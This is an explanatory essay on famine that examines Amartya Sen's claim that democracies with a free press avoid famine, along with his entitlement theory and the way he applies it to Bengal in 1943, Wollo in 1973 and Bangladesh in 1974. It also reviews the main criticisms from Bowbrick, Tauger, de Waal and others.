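# Famine, entitlement failure and the claim that democracy prevents slow disasters

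## What is a famine, and what exactly did Sen claim about democracy?

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1998, argued that people starve in famines when they lose the means to obtain food, which can happen while food is available. He also argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies with a free press, because elections and newspapers put governments under pressure to act in time. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, held that voting, criticism and protest help to prevent economic and social disasters in general, and that famine is only the easiest case to analyse. The argument fits slow disasters best, because they build over months or years, which leaves time to see them and act.

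### Famine, excess deaths and chronic undernutrition

Evaluating the claim that democracies have no famines requires a definition of famine. *Making Famine History* (Ó Gráda, 2007) defines it as a widespread lack of food that leads directly to excess mortality, whether from starvation or from illnesses brought on by hunger. In most famines, infectious disease kills more people than literal starvation does. Poor harvests and soaring prices often come first, but they do not by themselves constitute a famine. Good relief can prevent deaths after a failed harvest, and some famines have occurred without an overall shortage of food.

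Excess mortality is the number of deaths above the baseline expected in normal conditions (Tufts Famine Hackathon, *Hackathon Glossary*). The figures are hard to find. Nobody registered deaths in Ireland in the 1840s, so historians project what the population would have been without the potato famine and compare that with the population that remained. For Bengal in 1943–44, Ó Gráda reports estimates from 0.8 million to 3.8 million dead, with a scholarly consensus of about 2.1 million; for China in 1959–61, the estimates range from 15 million to 43 million. Official figures given during a famine can be much less accurate. At the height of the Bengal famine, the British Secretary of State for India put the weekly toll at about one thousand, when the true figure was about forty thousand.

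Chronic undernutrition is a persistent shortfall in diet that harms health and growth without a sudden peak in deaths. Rubin (2019), in *Famine Ethics*, describes how it can last for years, stunting children and raising infant and maternal mortality. It is also far more common than famine. Rubin cites an estimate of 820 million people who suffer from hunger, compared with some 20 million who are vulnerable to famine. Chronic undernutrition kills people every year, so these deaths are part of baseline mortality, and a method that counts excess deaths will miss them. Sen made the same distinction in a 1990 lecture, *Public Action to Remedy Hunger* (Sen 1998), contrasting famines, which are transient and violent, with persistent undernourishment, which attracts less notice. His claim about democracy applies only to famines.

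### The IPC thresholds

Relief agencies have to recognise a famine while it is happening, long before the full death toll is known. Their standard tool is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale that governments, United Nations agencies and charities apply to particular areas. The table follows USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2023), with the remaining figures for Phase 5 taken from FEWS NET (2024), the American-funded famine early warning network.

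| Phase of the area | Households | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | more than 80% in Phase 1 | under 5% | under 1 |
| 2 Stressed | at least 20% in Phase 2 or worse | 5–10% | under 1 |
| 3 Crisis | at least 20% in Phase 3 or worse | 10–15% | under 1 |
| 4 Emergency | at least 20% in Phase 4 or worse | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5 Famine | at least 20% in extreme lack of food | at least 30% of children under five | at least 2 |

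UN News' *What is famine?* adds a separate death rate for children, four per 10,000 a day. Households can be in Phase 5, labelled "Catastrophe", even when their area is not in Famine. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) explains that this happens when fewer than a fifth of the people are in Phase 5, or when malnutrition and deaths have not yet reached the thresholds. The IPC has a further category, "Famine Likely", for cases where investigators cannot collect enough data for a full classification.

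Several bodies share the decision on whether the thresholds are met. Analysts in the country examine data from the World Food Programme, other relief organisations and government agencies. If their analysis points to a current or potential famine, a special procedure sends the case to a Famine Review Committee, according to the IPC's fact sheet. The IPC does not declare famine itself. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, it provides analysis that governments and others can use to do so, while according to Concern Worldwide's *What is famine*, the declaration is up to individual governments. A formal declaration may therefore depend on a government that is reluctant to make one.

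The thresholds measure how intense a famine is in a given area, not how many people it kills. Two deaths per 10,000 people a day means twenty deaths a day in a district of 100,000, which would kill about 7 percent of them in a year. The Chinese famine of 1959–61, probably the largest in history, killed some 2 percent of the population on the lowest of the estimates above. If analysts had treated all of China as one area, the famine would not have reached Phase 5. A small district can meet every threshold with a few hundred dead.

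### Why there is time to act

Famine happens slowly, unlike an earthquake or a flood, as Action Against Hunger's *What is famine* points out. In a farming district, it unfolds roughly as follows. The rains fail, and landowners who expect a thin harvest hire fewer labourers. The labourers lose their wages well before the district runs out of grain. Food prices rise, sometimes only because traders expect a shortage. Families eat less and then sell what they own, and herders get less and less grain for each animal because so many others are selling too. When nothing is left to sell, people leave home to look for work or to beg. Disease spreads where they crowd together, and most of the deaths come in these late stages.

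A famine often takes more than one season to develop, so the first bad harvest is a warning. The worst famines in history followed consecutive failures of the staple crop, and Ó Gráda suggests that Ireland might have avoided the Great Famine if potato blight had not struck in both 1845 and 1846.

His account of Niger in 2004–05 shows how long the interval can be and how little outsiders may use it. Before the end of 2004, the American early warning system had listed the country as needing urgent attention. The World Food Programme drew attention to the crisis in March 2005 but failed to attract donors. Médecins sans Frontières, a medical charity, warned of it in April, and the early warning system classified it as an "emergency" in June. Television and newspapers began covering it in July. Food and medicine began to arrive in large quantities in August, at least seven months after the first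 alert.

Still, Rubin argues that political and social conditions can turn a bad situation into a catastrophe, so he rejects the picture of famine as the last point on a steady decline in nutrition. He says the 2011 Somali famine killed 260,000 people in a matter of weeks. The months of warning come before such a catastrophe. In the World Food Programme (WFP) scheme, Phase 4 is already "the final warning for action".

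### Sen's claim in its successive wordings

*Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen's best-known book on the subject, is about entitlement, his term for the set of goods a person can legally obtain. It does not consider the role of democracy. According to a press article that Kituuka (2010) reposted, Sen's claim about democracy originated in news that reached him soon after the book appeared, when the scale of the Chinese famine was becoming known abroad.

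The early version of Sen's claim compared India with China. In December 1982, in an essay for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that India had had "no major famines since independence", while China had lost many millions of people in a famine that hardly anyone outside the country had heard of. He argued that even a fraction of China's death toll would have caused a storm in the Indian newspapers and turmoil in parliament, and that the government would almost certainly have had to resign.

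Five years later, Sen (1987) described the mechanism more closely in *Food and Freedom*. British administrators had drawn up Famine Codes in the 1880s that set rules for relief, but governments often invoked them too late. Sen argued that opposition parties and a relatively free news system had given independent India the "political triggering mechanism" that the Codes lacked.

The version that became famous covers all of history. In *Insurance Against Famine*, Sen (1998) denied that any "substantial famine" had ever struck a country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. He listed the conditions as independence, regular elections, opposition parties and newspapers free to criticise. The July 1999 essay in the *Journal of Democracy* includes independence in the main claim. *Development as Freedom*, a book of the same year, makes a stronger claim that omits both "substantial"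 and the free press. Daniel (2005), in *Sen on famines and democracy*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes it as saying that no famine has ever taken place "in a functioning democracy", rich or poor. A reader's comment below the post notes that the book elsewhere has "functioning multiparty democracy". *The Idea of Justice* (2009) again limits the claim by size, at least for India. Hamilton, in *Amartya Sen said no democracy, with a free press, has ever had*, quotes the judgement that Indian democracy had been enough to eliminate "major famines".

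Sen seems to have regarded all this as one thesis. For anyone looking for a counterexample the differences are considerable.

### What the qualifiers exclude

"Substantial" and "major" imply a minimum size but don't specify it. They clearly exclude the pockets of acute starvation that Indian journalists were reporting in 1982, which Sen mentioned, and presumably an event like Malawi's in 2002, which killed fewer than a thousand people according to Ó Gráda. It is unclear whether 50,000 deaths would be enough. The IPC's thresholds don't help, because they concern intensity, not size.

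The word "independent" excludes colonies, and therefore the Bengal famine of 1943, which happened four years before British rule ended. It also excludes the Irish famine of the 1840s, if one accepts Sen's description of Ireland as "under alien rule". Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom and had a free press, though few of its people could vote.

"Functioning" is harder to define. Sen does not equate democracy with majority rule; he also requires civil liberties, respect for legal entitlements, open discussion and uncensored news. The word "multiparty" excludes one-party states. Daniel takes "functioning" to include the ability to govern as well, so the claim does not cover a state that holds elections but does not control its territory. As readers of his post noticed, if a famine is enough to show that a democracy was not functioning, the claim is true by definition. Testing it requires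 deciding whether a country was a functioning democracy before checking whether it had a famine.

Daniel reads a "relatively free press" as one whose newspapers would report a famine if there were one. He thought in 2005 that Zimbabwe's papers would do so despite censorship and the harassment of journalists, and that Burma's would not. The press condition gives a second reason for setting Bengal aside. Hamilton, drawing on Sen, recounts that in 1943 the colonial government restricted reporting and the British-owned papers chose to keep silent about the famine.

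### The incentive effect and the information effect

Sen's explanation has two parts. The first is the incentive effect, which is that rulers act because they would lose office if they didn't. Rulers do not go hungry in a famine, so they need some other reason to care about it. The victims' votes give them little reason, since a famine normally affects well under 10 percent of the population. In Hamilton's account, the threat comes from the rest of the population, because public discussion moves them to protest against an uncaring government and try to bring it down.

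Through the information effect, rulers act because free reporting tells them what is happening. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation, no collective farm in China wanted to admit failure, and local party officials competing for credit in Beijing concealed it. The authorities came to believe they had 100 million metric tons more grain than they did. Mao later conceded that without democracy there could be no communication between top and bottom. Sen remarked that Mao's point covered only the informational half of the case for democracy.

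A government can have information about a famine and still lack the incentive to relieve it. In 1943 the governor of Bengal explained in an official communication that he had not declared a famine because a declaration would have obliged him to take the measures the Famine Code required. Sen cites the message as evidence of how low a priority relief could be for a government that did not have to fear voters. On his account, the Chinese government lacked both the information and the incentive during the famine of 1958–61.

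### The argument in numbered premises

Sen never set the argument out as a list. Put together from the works above, it needs at least these premises:

1. A famine gives visible signs for months before most of its victims die.
2. Even a poor government can afford to prevent it. Sen's remedy is to restore lost incomes, for instance through relief works, public employment offered in a crisis so that people can earn money or food. Daniel reconstructs the cost: the poorest tenth of a population may consume only 3 percent of national income, so making good a loss of half of that takes 1.5 percent.
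3. Where the press is relatively free, journalists find the signs and publish them, and the news reaches both rulers and the public.
4. Enough people who are not themselves starving regard famine as intolerable and blame the government for it.
5. Elections, opposition parties and public criticism turn that blame into a real risk of losing office, and rulers want to avoid the risk.
6. A government that knows of the danger and fears the consequences acts before mass death begins, and its administration is able to deliver the relief.

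If all six hold, an independent democracy with a relatively free press will not have a substantial famine. A country without elections will not necessarily have one either, because an autocrat may have other reasons to feed people.

The premises are also distinct from the historical claim that such a famine has never happened. One clear counterexample would refute that claim, though the premises might still describe a strong tendency. The absence of any counterexample would not show that newspapers and elections prevented famine, since famine is also closely tied to poverty and many democracies are rich.

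## How can people starve when there is food?

Sen's view that even a poor government can afford to prevent famine rests on his earlier argument about what causes famine. The usual explanation, known as food availability decline, was that famine comes when the food supply per person drops sharply below its past level. Officials who believe this watch for grain shortages. In *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, Sen (1981) replied that famines often occur when supplies are moderate or good, without any significant fall in food per person. He proposed studying instead the legal means by which people get food, and how they lose those means.

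### Endowments, exchange and the starvation set

Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, begins with ownership. A man owns a loaf of bread because he bought it with money from selling a bamboo umbrella, which he made with bamboo from land he inherited from his father. Each step is legitimate under the rules of his society, and a person risks starving when no such series of steps leads to enough food. Sen uses "entitlement" to mean what the law allows, whether or not the law is fair. In Bengal in 1943, people died in front of well-stocked food shops protected by the state, and nobody had violated their entitlements, because they had no legal claim to the food.

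The formal version needs little mathematics. A person's endowment, *x*, is a list of what he owns, including land, animals and his own labour power. Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, counts skills and membership of a community as well. The exchange entitlement mapping, *E*, is the relation between an endowment and everything its owner could turn it into. It covers production (what a field yields for a given amount of work), exchange (wages, prices and whether there is any work to be had) and transfers such as unemployment benefit. Applied to *x*, it gives the entitlement set *E*(*x*), which contains every combination of goods that the person could legally obtain. He will end up with only one of them, but the question is whether any of them includes enough food. If *F* is the set of combinations that meet his minimum food requirement, the starvation set is

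*S* = { *x* : *E*(*x*) and *F* have no member in common }.

Someone whose endowment lies in *S* will starve unless he steals food or receives charity. The model excludes both because he has no legal claim to either, but it includes state benefits to which he has a right. Sen thought these benefits, not high average incomes, prevented mass unemployment in Britain and America from causing widespread starvation.

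A case with two goods makes the geometry clear. Suppose a person owns *f* kilograms of food and *n* units of something else, and the market gives him *r* kilograms of food for each unit. He needs *A* kilograms. He is in the starvation set when

*f* + *rn* < *A*.

He can starve because he loses part of what he owns, so that *f* or *n* falls, or because *r* falls while he still owns as much as before. Only someone whose own food covers the requirement, with *f* at least as large as *A*, is safe whatever happens to prices, and few of the rural poor have that much.

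For a whole occupation, Sen simplified further. The most food a member can command is *q* × (*p* / *p*<sub>food</sub>), where *q* is the amount of his product or labour he can sell or consume, *p* is its price and *p*<sub>food</sub> is the price of food. A direct entitlement failure occurs when people who eat their own produce grow less of it. A trade entitlement failure occurs when people who buy their food can get less of it through trade, because the price ratio moves against them, they have less to sell, or they have fewer buyers. Osmani gives the example of a fisherman who lives on rice, and who suffers a trade failure if he loses his boat, catches too little, or finds that the price of fish has slumped against that of rice. Some people can suffer both kinds of failure at once, such as herders who drink their animals' milk and also sell animals for grain.

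Sen's first version of the exchange entitlement mapping, in 1977, left out production, so a peasant who starved after his crop failed did not count as a case of exchange entitlement failure. Osmani thinks this wording, which Sen had dropped by 1981, caused some of the later confusion about what Sen was claiming.

The model also predicts who will suffer. A landless labourer and a landless sharecropper may be equally poor, each owning only his labour. But if a cyclone destroys part of the crop, the labourer may lose his job, while the sharecropper still gets his share of what is left. He gets it in grain, which he can eat without having to buy food. When food prices rise quickly, labourers, barbers and weavers should therefore do worse than sharecroppers who are equally poor in normal times.

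### An invented example

Suppose a farm labourer works every day, and a day's wage buys 4 kg of rice. His family needs 2 kg a day. Then the price of rice doubles while his wage stays the same, so a day's wage buys 2 kg, just enough if the family spends money on nothing else. When the landowners cut his work to every second day, his wages buy an average of 1 kg a day, half of what the family needs.

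The district's harvest has not changed. The 3 kg a day that the family can no longer buy has gone to households whose incomes kept up with the price, to a merchant's store, or to a town where people pay more. Neither the lost work nor the higher price would have been enough on its own to starve the family, because half the work at the old price would still have paid for 2 kg a day. A sharecropper next door who eats rice from his own share does not need to buy any at the new price. An official who recorded only the harvest, and not wages, prices and days of work, would miss that the amount of rice the labourer can buy has fallen by three quarters.

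### Bengal, 1943

The official Famine Inquiry Commission blamed the Bengal famine mainly on a serious shortage of rice. The Japanese had occupied Burma in 1942, which stopped rice imports from there. A cyclone, floods and a fungus disease then damaged the winter crop, the largest of the year. It came to 83 percent of the average for the preceding four years.

Sen added up the Commission's own figures and came to a different conclusion. He counted the winter crop harvested the previous December, the year's two smaller crops and net imports. By this count, the 1943 supply was only about 5 percent below the average of the preceding five years, and 13 percent above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. He then deliberately adjusted the figures to favour the explanation he was attacking. With wheat included and a generous allowance for population growth, food per head was still about 9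 percent higher than in 1941. It was almost 7 percent higher without the extra grain that arrived in the last quarter of 1943, too late for many of the victims.

The comparison with 1941 is less reassuring than it sounds, because supply that year was about 16 percent below the five-year average by the same figures. Still, Bengal had no famine in 1941. The Commission attributed the difference to a fall in the stock of rice carried over from earlier harvests, but nobody had data on that stock. Sen could only argue from two- and three-year averages of supply that the stock was unlikely to have collapsed. Other economists have since disputed the crop estimates.

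Prices are less uncertain. Wholesale rice in Calcutta cost 13 to 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kg) in December 1942 and 37 rupees in August 1943. Sen traced wages using the log books of a farm and a dairy at Sriniketan, in Birbhum district, which recorded the daily pay of unskilled men.

| Month | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of rice (rupees per seer) | Rice that a day's wage bought (December 1941 = 100) |
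|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 100 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 79 |

A seer is a little under a kilogram, so a day's wage bought about 2.5 kg of rice at the end of 1941 and about 0.6 kg in May 1943. These records come from one locality, but the Commission's rougher figures for the whole province show a similar trend. Sen had very little evidence of how many days people worked. Wages fell in November 1942, when they normally rise, and he took this as a possible sign that work was scarce.

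People who could barely afford rice stopped paying for other things, which spread the distress to more occupations. By the summer of 1943, the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941. Milk and fish, which were luxuries for most villagers, also lost much of their value against rice.

Sen called the Bengal famine of 1943 a "boom famine". The government was paying for military construction partly by printing money, and people on the war payroll could outbid farm labourers for food. In Calcutta, official and employers' schemes guaranteed supplies to more than a million workers and their dependants. Farmers and traders held back rice from the winter crop because they expected the price to keep rising, so a moderate shortfall in the harvest became an exceptional shortfall in the rice reaching the market. A ban on exports between provinces also kept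 cheaper rice out of Bengal.

The best evidence on who died comes from K. Mukerji's small survey of five villages in Faridpur district in early 1944. In those villages, 40 percent of agricultural labourers' families had been "wiped off" during 1943, compared with 10 percent of artisans' families and 6 percent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues covered 386 villages, but they measured destitution, not death. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6 percent of fishing families became destitute, as did 4.6 percent of agricultural labourers' families and 1.3 percent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. The army had made things worse for fishermen by removing boats from much of the delta so that the Japanese could not use them.

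This is the pattern Sen predicted, and the gap between labourers and sharecroppers is hard to explain by poverty alone. But the pattern does not show why the price of rice rose. A real shortage would also have driven up the price and ruined those who bought their food with money wages. Sen accepted that when a shortage causes starvation, it does so through the same fall in what people can buy. His case against food availability decline in Bengal therefore depends on the supply figures.

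### Wollo, 1973

The Ethiopian famine of 1972–74, which killed between 50,000 and 200,000 people, began with a drought. In Wollo, a province in the north-east, the main rains failed in mid-1972 and the spring rains failed almost completely in early 1973. Nobody disputes that Wollo's harvest was disastrous, but Sen argued that the national harvest was not. An agricultural survey in November 1972 rated output as normal in 65 percent of districts, above normal in 14 percent and below normal in 21 percent. He calculated that even if the worst-hit districts had grown nothing, national output would have been down by 7 percent. The method is crude because it counts large and small districts equally, but the Food and Agriculture Organization's estimate of calories per head was also only 3 percent lower in 1973 than in 1972.

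Bad roads were one explanation for why food from the rest of the country did not reach Wollo, but Sen pointed out that the main north–south highway ran through the worst-affected area, where hungry people were stopping buses and cars to beg for food. Some grain even left Wollo for Addis Ababa and Asmara during the famine. Grain prices in Dessie, the province's main market, are the most striking evidence against a transport bottleneck. If people had money and lorries could not get through, prices should have risen sharply. In 1973 white sorghum cost exactly what it had cost on average in 1970–72, and no crop's price was more than 10 percent higher. These are yearly averages and could hide a brief rise, which some observers did report, but they are still very hard to reconcile with a bottleneck.

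A Wollo farmer whose crop failed lost both the food he would have eaten and the income he might have used to buy other food. In Sen's terms, this was a direct failure, and the farmer could not make up for it through trade. Because so many people lost their incomes at once, demand for grain fell along with supply, and the price hardly changed. Farmers dismissed their servants and turned out dependent relatives, who were among the first to take to the roads. Weavers and craftsmen lost their customers. Tenants and small landowners made up the largest group of destitute people, but the Afar, who are nomadic herders, probably suffered most relative to their numbers.

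Herding families in Ethiopia typically got about half their calories by selling animals and buying grain. Animal calories normally cost about twice as much as grain calories, so this trade let a family live on a smaller herd. In a drought the animals grow thin and everyone needs to sell, which drives down the price of animals. Animals are also a herder's savings, and he has to sell a whole one even when he needs only a little grain. The Afar had also lost dry-season pasture that their herds relied on when companies took over some 50,000 hectares of good land in the Awash Valley for cotton and sugar in 1970–71.

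Sen could measure the combined effect in Harerghe, a province further south and east where the famine peaked in 1974. In the three pastoral areas studied there, the amount of grain an average herd would buy had fallen by between 84 and 92 percent. In two of them, the northern and southern Ogaden, the worse exchange rate between animals and grain contributed more to this fall than animal deaths did. The calculation relies on people's memories of normal prices, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Consistent with the herders' losses, mortality among children under five roughly tripled among herders and hardly changed among farmers.

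### Bangladesh, 1974, and a case that did not fit

Sen included Bangladesh in 1974 among the famines that occurred without a significant decline in food per head. In *Development as Freedom* he wrote that there was more food per head in 1974 than in any other year between 1971 and 1976. Sen's explanation was that summer floods stopped labourers from earning their usual wages for transplanting rice, while expectations of a shortage pushed up the price of the rice already available. The crop damaged by the floods was not due until around December, after the famine had ended.

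Sen did not rule out food shortage as the cause of every famine he studied. In the six countries of the West African Sahel, food output per head in 1973 was 24 to 43 percent lower than in the early 1960s, and he said that the data did not refute an explanation by food shortage. As Osmani observes, every entitlement failure comes by definition from a smaller endowment or a worse mapping, so no famine could disprove that part of Sen's theory. Evidence can, however, count against the claim that a particular famine occurred without a fall in the food supply.

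### What relief has to restore

Officials who wait for a measured food shortage may act too late to prevent a famine. In December 1942 the Government of India estimated that the country was short of 140,000 tons of rice and 650,000 tons of millet. The Secretary of State in London noted that this was not catastrophic in a cereal crop of 60 to 70 million tons, and in January the British government turned down most of a request to import 600,000 tons of wheat. Late that month the Viceroy still hoped to extract rice from Bengal for Ceylon. Sen judged that the government's estimate of the food supply was about right but that it was "disastrously wrong in its theory of famines".

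Wages measured in rice would have given an earlier warning. In Birbhum they had fallen to 38 percent of their former level by November 1942, months before the worst of the starvation. But they recovered to 75 percent by February, and an official who watched nothing else might have relaxed just before the collapse. The right indicator depends on what the people at risk have to sell. In Wollo, grain prices would have given hardly any warning, and the sign was low livestock prices, which the Ministry of Agriculture reported in March 1973.

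Sen's remedy of restoring lost incomes follows from his diagnosis. In the invented example, a public job at the old wage on each idle day would bring the family back to 2 kg a day, and so would a grant of the same value. Where traders can move grain freely, they also bring in food to sell to people who now have money. If Wollo's farmers had received cash early in 1973, merchants would have had a reason to send grain up the highway to Dessie. Dreze and Sen (1989), in *Hunger and Public Action*, count on this response, but they also want the state to distribute some food itself, to keep private traders from colluding.

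Cash alone would have been riskier in Bengal, where demand was already too high for the amount of rice reaching the market. Giving labourers more money could have raised the price again and pushed other families into hunger. Sen held that ending a famine, whatever its cause, requires a large public supply of food, both to feed people and to convince hoarders that the price will fall. He therefore saw no reason to drop the usual criticism of the British for refusing shipments. Bengal's governor, who did not invoke the Famine Code, told the Viceroy that he lacked the food for its rations.

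Relief also has to reach the right people while they still need it. By November 1973, when the worst of the famine in Wollo was over, the Ethiopian government had distributed 12,000 tonnes of grain nationwide, about 6,500 of them in Wollo. Between then and December 1974, foreign donors sent 126,000 tonnes. Wollo and its northern neighbour Tigrai received 70 percent of the foreign aid, while Harerghe, where the herders were now starving, received 8 percent.

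## Where does the entitlement account fall short?

Sen's critics dispute his facts about Bengal, his best-known example of a famine without a large fall in the food supply. They also argue that a model of legal ownership and exchange leaves out much of what happens in a famine, especially during a war.

### How small was Bengal's 1942 harvest?

Sen calculated that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was about 5 percent below its recent average but higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, estimates that the winter crop of December 1942 was about 40 percent below normal. Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, reports two more estimates, one by Bengal's agriculture minister and one by a leading merchant. The figures are hard to compare because they measure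 different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Sen | all rice supplied in 1943 with the average of the preceding five years | about 5% |
| Official figure | winter crop of 1942 with the average of the preceding four | 17% |
| Bowbrick | winter crop of 1942 with a normal one | about 40% |
| Agriculture minister, February 1943 | rice production in 1942–43 with Bengal's needs | 2.4 million tons out of 9.3 million (26%) |
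| Merchant | rice available in 1943, including old stocks and the August crop, with Bengal's needs | 1 million tons |

Nobody had measured the 1942 rice crop, and Bengal had no sample survey of rice until after the famine. Officials estimated the area under rice, assumed a normal yield per acre, and judged what fraction of normal the year's crop would reach. *Professor Sen's version*, an essay on Bowbrick's website, shows how far such estimates could be from survey results. For jute, the survey figure was 2.6 percent above the official one in 1941 and 52 percent above it in 1946. An error that changes from year to year, unlike a constant one, could reverse Sen's comparison of 1943 with 1941.

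In The New York Review of Books in 2011, the historian Mark Tauger made the related charge that Sen had treated crop forecasts as if they were actual harvests. He cited plant scientists who said that the brown spot fungus was exceptionally virulent in 1942 and that the weather had helped it spread all over Bengal. Sen replied that he had only started from the forecasts and had relied on the Famine Inquiry Commission's corrected series. He said the scientists' crop data came from research stations in two of Bengal's 27 districts. The Commission knew about the cyclone and the disease when it reported in 1945, but still judged the shortage in the winter crop "less serious than in 1941". Sen also cited George Blyn's study of Indian agriculture, which gave a higher yield per acre for 1942–43 than for 1940–41.

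Sen was right that a total for the province cannot be derived from two research stations, but his corrected series also has a weakness. According to Tauger, the Commission revised the acreage but kept the same forecast yields, and Sen's reply does not show otherwise. Since a fungus reduces yield and not acreage, this correction would miss any damage that the forecasters had missed. They had accounted for some of it, since Ó Gráda notes that the final forecasts implied a fall of more than half from the previous year's crop in six districts. But he also reports that people did not realise the extent of the damage until after the harvest.

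His best evidence for a shortage comes from searches for hoarded rice and from prices, not from crop statistics. If Bengal had nearly enough rice and the poor could not get it, someone else must have eaten it or stored it. In June 1943 the provincial government sent local committees and 30,000 temporary workers to look for hoards in the countryside. In August 2,850 officers searched Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The minister in charge at first claimed that owners had moved rice into the jungle. By September, officials in Delhi were reporting that the searches had found a little over 300,000 tons in the districts, almost none of it surplus, and practically no hoards in Calcutta. Prices also suggest a shortage. After the good harvest of late 1943, traders with large hidden stocks would have had to sell, and the price should have collapsed. Instead, rice in early 1944 cost about as much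 in real terms as it had two years earlier.

Bowbrick argues that extra eating cannot account for the missing rice either, because some groups would have had to eat between two and six times their usual amount. The multiple is that large only if few people ate more. If a tenth of the population lost half its food, the other nine tenths could have eaten all of it by consuming less than 6 percent more each. The failed search for hoards is therefore better evidence than this calculation.

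Bengal probably had a real food shortage, larger than Sen allowed. Ó Gráda thinks that nobody can now establish its size accurately, but that Bengal could have coped with it in peacetime. Even Osmani, who defends Sen's model, finds the reconstruction of the supply data by Omkar Goswami, one of Sen's critics, close to convincing.

A shortage in the province as a whole still doesn't explain who died. Nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 occurred in the east, although the harvest had fallen furthest in the west. Across 24 districts, Ó Gráda found that the local fall in agricultural output did not help predict the rise in the death rate. The sample is small, but the result fits the market evidence. Eastern districts normally had to bring in food, and at the height of the famine rice cost far more there than in the west. He takes this as support for an entitlement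 approach.

### Would Sen's diagnosis have led to the wrong relief?

Bowbrick also objected on practical grounds, arguing in 1986 that anyone who blames distribution will neglect to import food and so make a famine worse. Officials did make this mistake in Bengal. According to *The Bengal Famine*, another essay on his website, the provincial government believed there was no real shortage and released grain in Calcutta to frighten hoarders into selling. Ó Gráda writes that the war cabinet in London thought grain imports would not solve a problem caused by hoarding. The cabinet offered 50,000 tons of Australian wheat as a "token shipment" and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley.

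But a shift in distribution can be a reason to import food. Osmani compares famine relief to earthquake relief, which does not require undoing the earthquake. If the poor have lost their command over food, giving them imported grain restores it, and may be easier than taking grain from those who now have it. Sen himself called for a large public supply of food whatever had caused the famine. The war cabinet's conclusion does not follow from his diagnosis, though a government reluctant to spare ships might still welcome it.

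### Hunger by choice and death from disease

Stephen Devereux, a development economist, reviewed the objections to the model itself in 2001. He concentrated on four limits that Sen had acknowledged in *Poverty and Famines*. People may choose to go hungry, victims may die of disease rather than starvation, ownership may be unclear, and people may take food by force.

Alex de Waal examined the first two limits in a study of African famines, *A Re‐assessment of Entitlement Theory in the Light of the Recent Famines* (1990). He found that many people went without food to avoid selling vital assets. For example, a family with an ox but no grain could sell the ox and eat until the next harvest, but it would then have nothing to plough with and would go hungry the year after. If it keeps the ox, it goes hungry now. Under the basic model, this family counts as safe because it could legally obtain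 enough food.

Osmani answers by extending the model over time. The family can have enough food in either year but not in both, so it has suffered an entitlement failure over the two years. This lets the theory explain the case, but an official using it would need to know what a family must keep to survive next year, as well as what it could buy today. Relief that starts only after the ox is gone is too late to save the next crop.

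Disease is harder to explain with the entitlement model. De Waal found that disease outbreaks, rather than undernutrition directly, caused most famine deaths. In Osmani's summary of this evidence, excess mortality across regions and social groups had little correlation with the extent of entitlement failure. War and migration crowd people together in dirty conditions, where even people with enough to eat can catch fatal infections. Osmani accepts this as a "genuine limitation" but replies that Sen's model is meant to explain how a famine begins, not how it develops.

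The reply is fair, but famine means a surge of deaths, so a theory of how it begins leaves out much of what relief has to prevent. In Bengal, farm labourers' families died out at far higher rates than sharecroppers', as Sen's model predicts. But when cholera broke out in Calcutta in May 1943, hungry migrants were queuing for hours outside the shops that sold food at controlled prices. An official could not have worked out from wages and grain prices where to send clean water.

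### Unclear ownership

To apply the model, one must know what each person owns, and in many poor societies this is not clear. Osmani therefore reads "legally" broadly, to include established custom as well as state law. This reading works as long as custom and state law agree. When companies took over the dry-season pasture of the Afar herders in Ethiopia, the herders lost part of their endowment if ownership rests on custom, but the pasture may never have been theirs if only formal title counts.

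The same difficulty arises within families. Wollo's farmers turned out dependent relatives who had been eating the family's grain. It is unclear whether these relatives had a right to the grain or received it as charity, which the model leaves out. Either way, they were left with nothing to eat, and an account of their hunger has to include the decision to turn them out.

### Who takes the food, and who profits

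The fourth limit, force, is the most serious. If raiders steal a herder's animals, the herder's endowment shrinks in the model exactly as it would if the animals had died in a drought. Replacing the animals may be enough relief after a drought, but after a raid the new animals may attract the raiders again. In a siege, people can have money and jobs while soldiers keep food from reaching them. The model includes the fall in how much food their money buys, but not the soldiers' orders.

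Osmani acknowledges that the entitlement approach does not cover crises that start with illegal claims on resources, but he thinks such crises are very rare on a mass scale. His view is hard to accept for Africa, where de Waal found that severe famine differed from ordinary poverty mainly in how far society collapsed, and that this collapse usually followed violence.

David Keen described such a famine in *The Benefits of Famine* (1994), his book on south-western Sudan in the 1980s. Militias with government backing raided the Dinka for cattle, and traders bought animals cheaply from desperate people and sold them grain at high prices. Keen argued that the Dinka's wealth had made them a target because they lacked the political power to protect it. Those who profit from a famine have a reason to obstruct relief, so more food or money will not necessarily end the famine.

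Amrita Rangasami argued in 1985 that famine is a long process in which some people gain what others lose, and that mass death is only its last stage. She thought Sen had studied only that stage. Bengal offers some support for her view. Ó Gráda counts 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and nearly 23 percent of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land. The price of land rose much less than the price of rice, so buyers with money or grain got land cheaply. Ó Gráda treats these sales as further evidence of a poor harvest, but families who cannot afford rice may have to sell land whatever the cause, so the sales are better evidence that some people profited.

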